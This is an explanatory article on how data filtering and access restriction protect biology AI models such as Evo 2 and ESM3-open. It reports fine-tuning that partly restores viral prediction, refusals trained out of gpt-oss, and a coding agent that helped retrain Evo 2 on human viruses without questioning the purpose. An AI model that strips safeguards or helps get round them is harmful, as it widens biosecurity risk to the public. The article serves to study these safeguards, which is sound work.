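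The exclusion appeared to work on the model as released. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses. Its predictions about mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. When prompted to write the genomes of such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological ai*.

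ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion weights, had a similar filter. According to the supplement to the ESM3 paper, the developers removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled viral proteins or proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow keywords related to viruses and toxins. All the outside scientists who reviewed the model before release thought its benefits greatly outweighed the risks. Maiwald and colleagues report that the filtering made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did little damage elsewhere.

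### Putting the viruses back

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well Evo 2's protection survives further training. They fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, and held back 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophage genomes.

They measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options among which it is choosing. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4, and one that always knows the next letter has a perplexity of 1. The median results were:

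| Model | The 110 viruses | The 12 held-back viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Before fine-tuning, Evo 2 did hardly better than guessing. Fine-tuning on the 110 human viruses made it much better at predicting them, but much of that improvement could be memorization. On viruses it had not trained on, perplexity fell by only 0.28, and the model fine-tuned on bacteriophages achieved about a third of that drop without seeing any human viruses. The difference between the two fine-tuned models on these new viruses was not statistically significant.

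A second test was closer to something an attacker might want. Black and colleagues asked whether the models could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, evade antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. Given one mutation that helps and one that doesn't, the model fine-tuned on human viruses would pick the helpful one about 59% of the time. The other two did no better than chance. EVEscape, an existing tool made for this task, gets about 80% right.

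Fine-tuning Evo 2 on a small amount of data restored some ability, but not enough to match a tool that is already public. Black and colleagues may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because limited computing power forced them to cut the stretch of DNA the model could read at once from a million letters to 4,096. They also tested only prediction, and left to future work whether fine-tuning would let Evo 2 write working viral genomes instead of random DNA.

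*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also uses Evo 2 to study filtering. It examines the model's internal signals as well as its output, because a model may hold useful information that its predictions do not reveal.

### The missing comparison

Black and colleagues report that fine-tuning recovered the lost ability "to some degree", but nobody knows how much was lost because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Guessing would rank 50% of the mutation pairs correctly. If an unfiltered version would have ranked 60% correctly, fine-tuning restored nine-tenths of the missing ability. If it would have ranked 80% correctly, fine-tuning restored less than a third.

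It is also unclear how much ability the filter removed from Evo 2, because an unfiltered version might also have been poor at some of the excluded viruses. Even without a filter, large biology models often do worse on viruses than specialized tools. When Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without filtering, the filter barely affected predictions for the influenza family. If they had seen only the filtered model, they might have blamed the filter for a weakness that the unfiltered one shared.

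Training an unfiltered twin would cost about as much as training the original model, and it would create the model that developers were trying to avoid. Smaller pairs of filtered and unfiltered models cost less, but filtering has had different effects at different sizes, so they are an imperfect guide to how it affects a large model.

A released model can still provide useful evidence without a twin. One successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful attack shows only that that attempt failed, and a better-equipped attacker may succeed later. A lack of known misuse also doesn't show that filtering prevented it. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse the model, or they used a better tool, or nobody discovered the misuse.

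Average scores can also misrepresent how dangerous a model is. Black and colleagues point out that someone seeking to cause harm can tolerate far more failures than a doctor developing a treatment. A model that usually produces nonsense but occasionally a working design might therefore be more dangerous than one with better average scores. They call for tests designed to rule out particular harms, but acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to conduct them.

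### Restricting access instead of erasing

A company that keeps its weights private can leave a dangerous capability in place and control who uses it. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

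This arrangement avoids much of the dual-use problem, since approved users can still draw on the model's full knowledge. Black and colleagues note that limiting what models know about viruses could slow the design of vaccines. The company also needs to train only one model. It can tighten the safeguards when it discovers a problem, or withdraw a customer's access. OpenAI acknowledges that it can do neither once attackers have downloaded gpt-oss.

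Restricting access can also make it acceptable to offer a more capable model. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025, even though it treated the model as having reached the High threshold in biology. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose safeguards anyone could remove, OpenAI checked that the model stayed below that threshold even when attacked.

But the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights of both Claude models. A thief who copied them would only have to train away the model's refusals, which Wallace and colleagues did to gpt-oss with little difficulty. A user might find a way around Fable's safeguards, and an approved organization might have a dishonest employee. Restrictions on customers also don't limit what an AI with aims of its own could do.

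Localisation methods such as GRAM could remove some of this risk. If the company deleted the sensitive modules from the public version, bypassing that version's safeguards would reveal much less. So far, researchers have tried GRAM only on models much smaller than commercial ones.

Weak safeguards on a closed model can also undermine filters on open ones. In March 2026, a researcher with no background in biology set out to repeat Black and colleagues' experiment using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the work took one weekend and about $760. Claude assembled the data, adapted existing software and ran the training without ever refusing or asking what the work was for.

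Median perplexity on the viruses used for training fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On new viruses it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but the test set was so small that this drop could have been due to chance. The researcher, Kamile Lukosiute, had also worked as an AI engineer and could use training software that was not public when Black and colleagues did their work. So the experiment doesn't show that a complete novice could do the same. Righetti and colleagues think that even the altered Evo 2 poses little risk, because other public models are better at some of the tasks that matter for misuse.

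Their result is more worrying for future models, because filtering protects most against people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model, and a coding agent can now supply much of that skill. Righetti and colleagues want AI companies to test whether their agents will help people alter biology models, and to consider limiting such help to approved users. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting access to new data on dangerous pathogens, since a coding agent cannot easily substitute for the DNA or the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes restricting only a narrow subset of new data, leaving most biological data open. These restrictions would do little to protect Evo 2, because the viral genomes its developers left out of its training data are already public.
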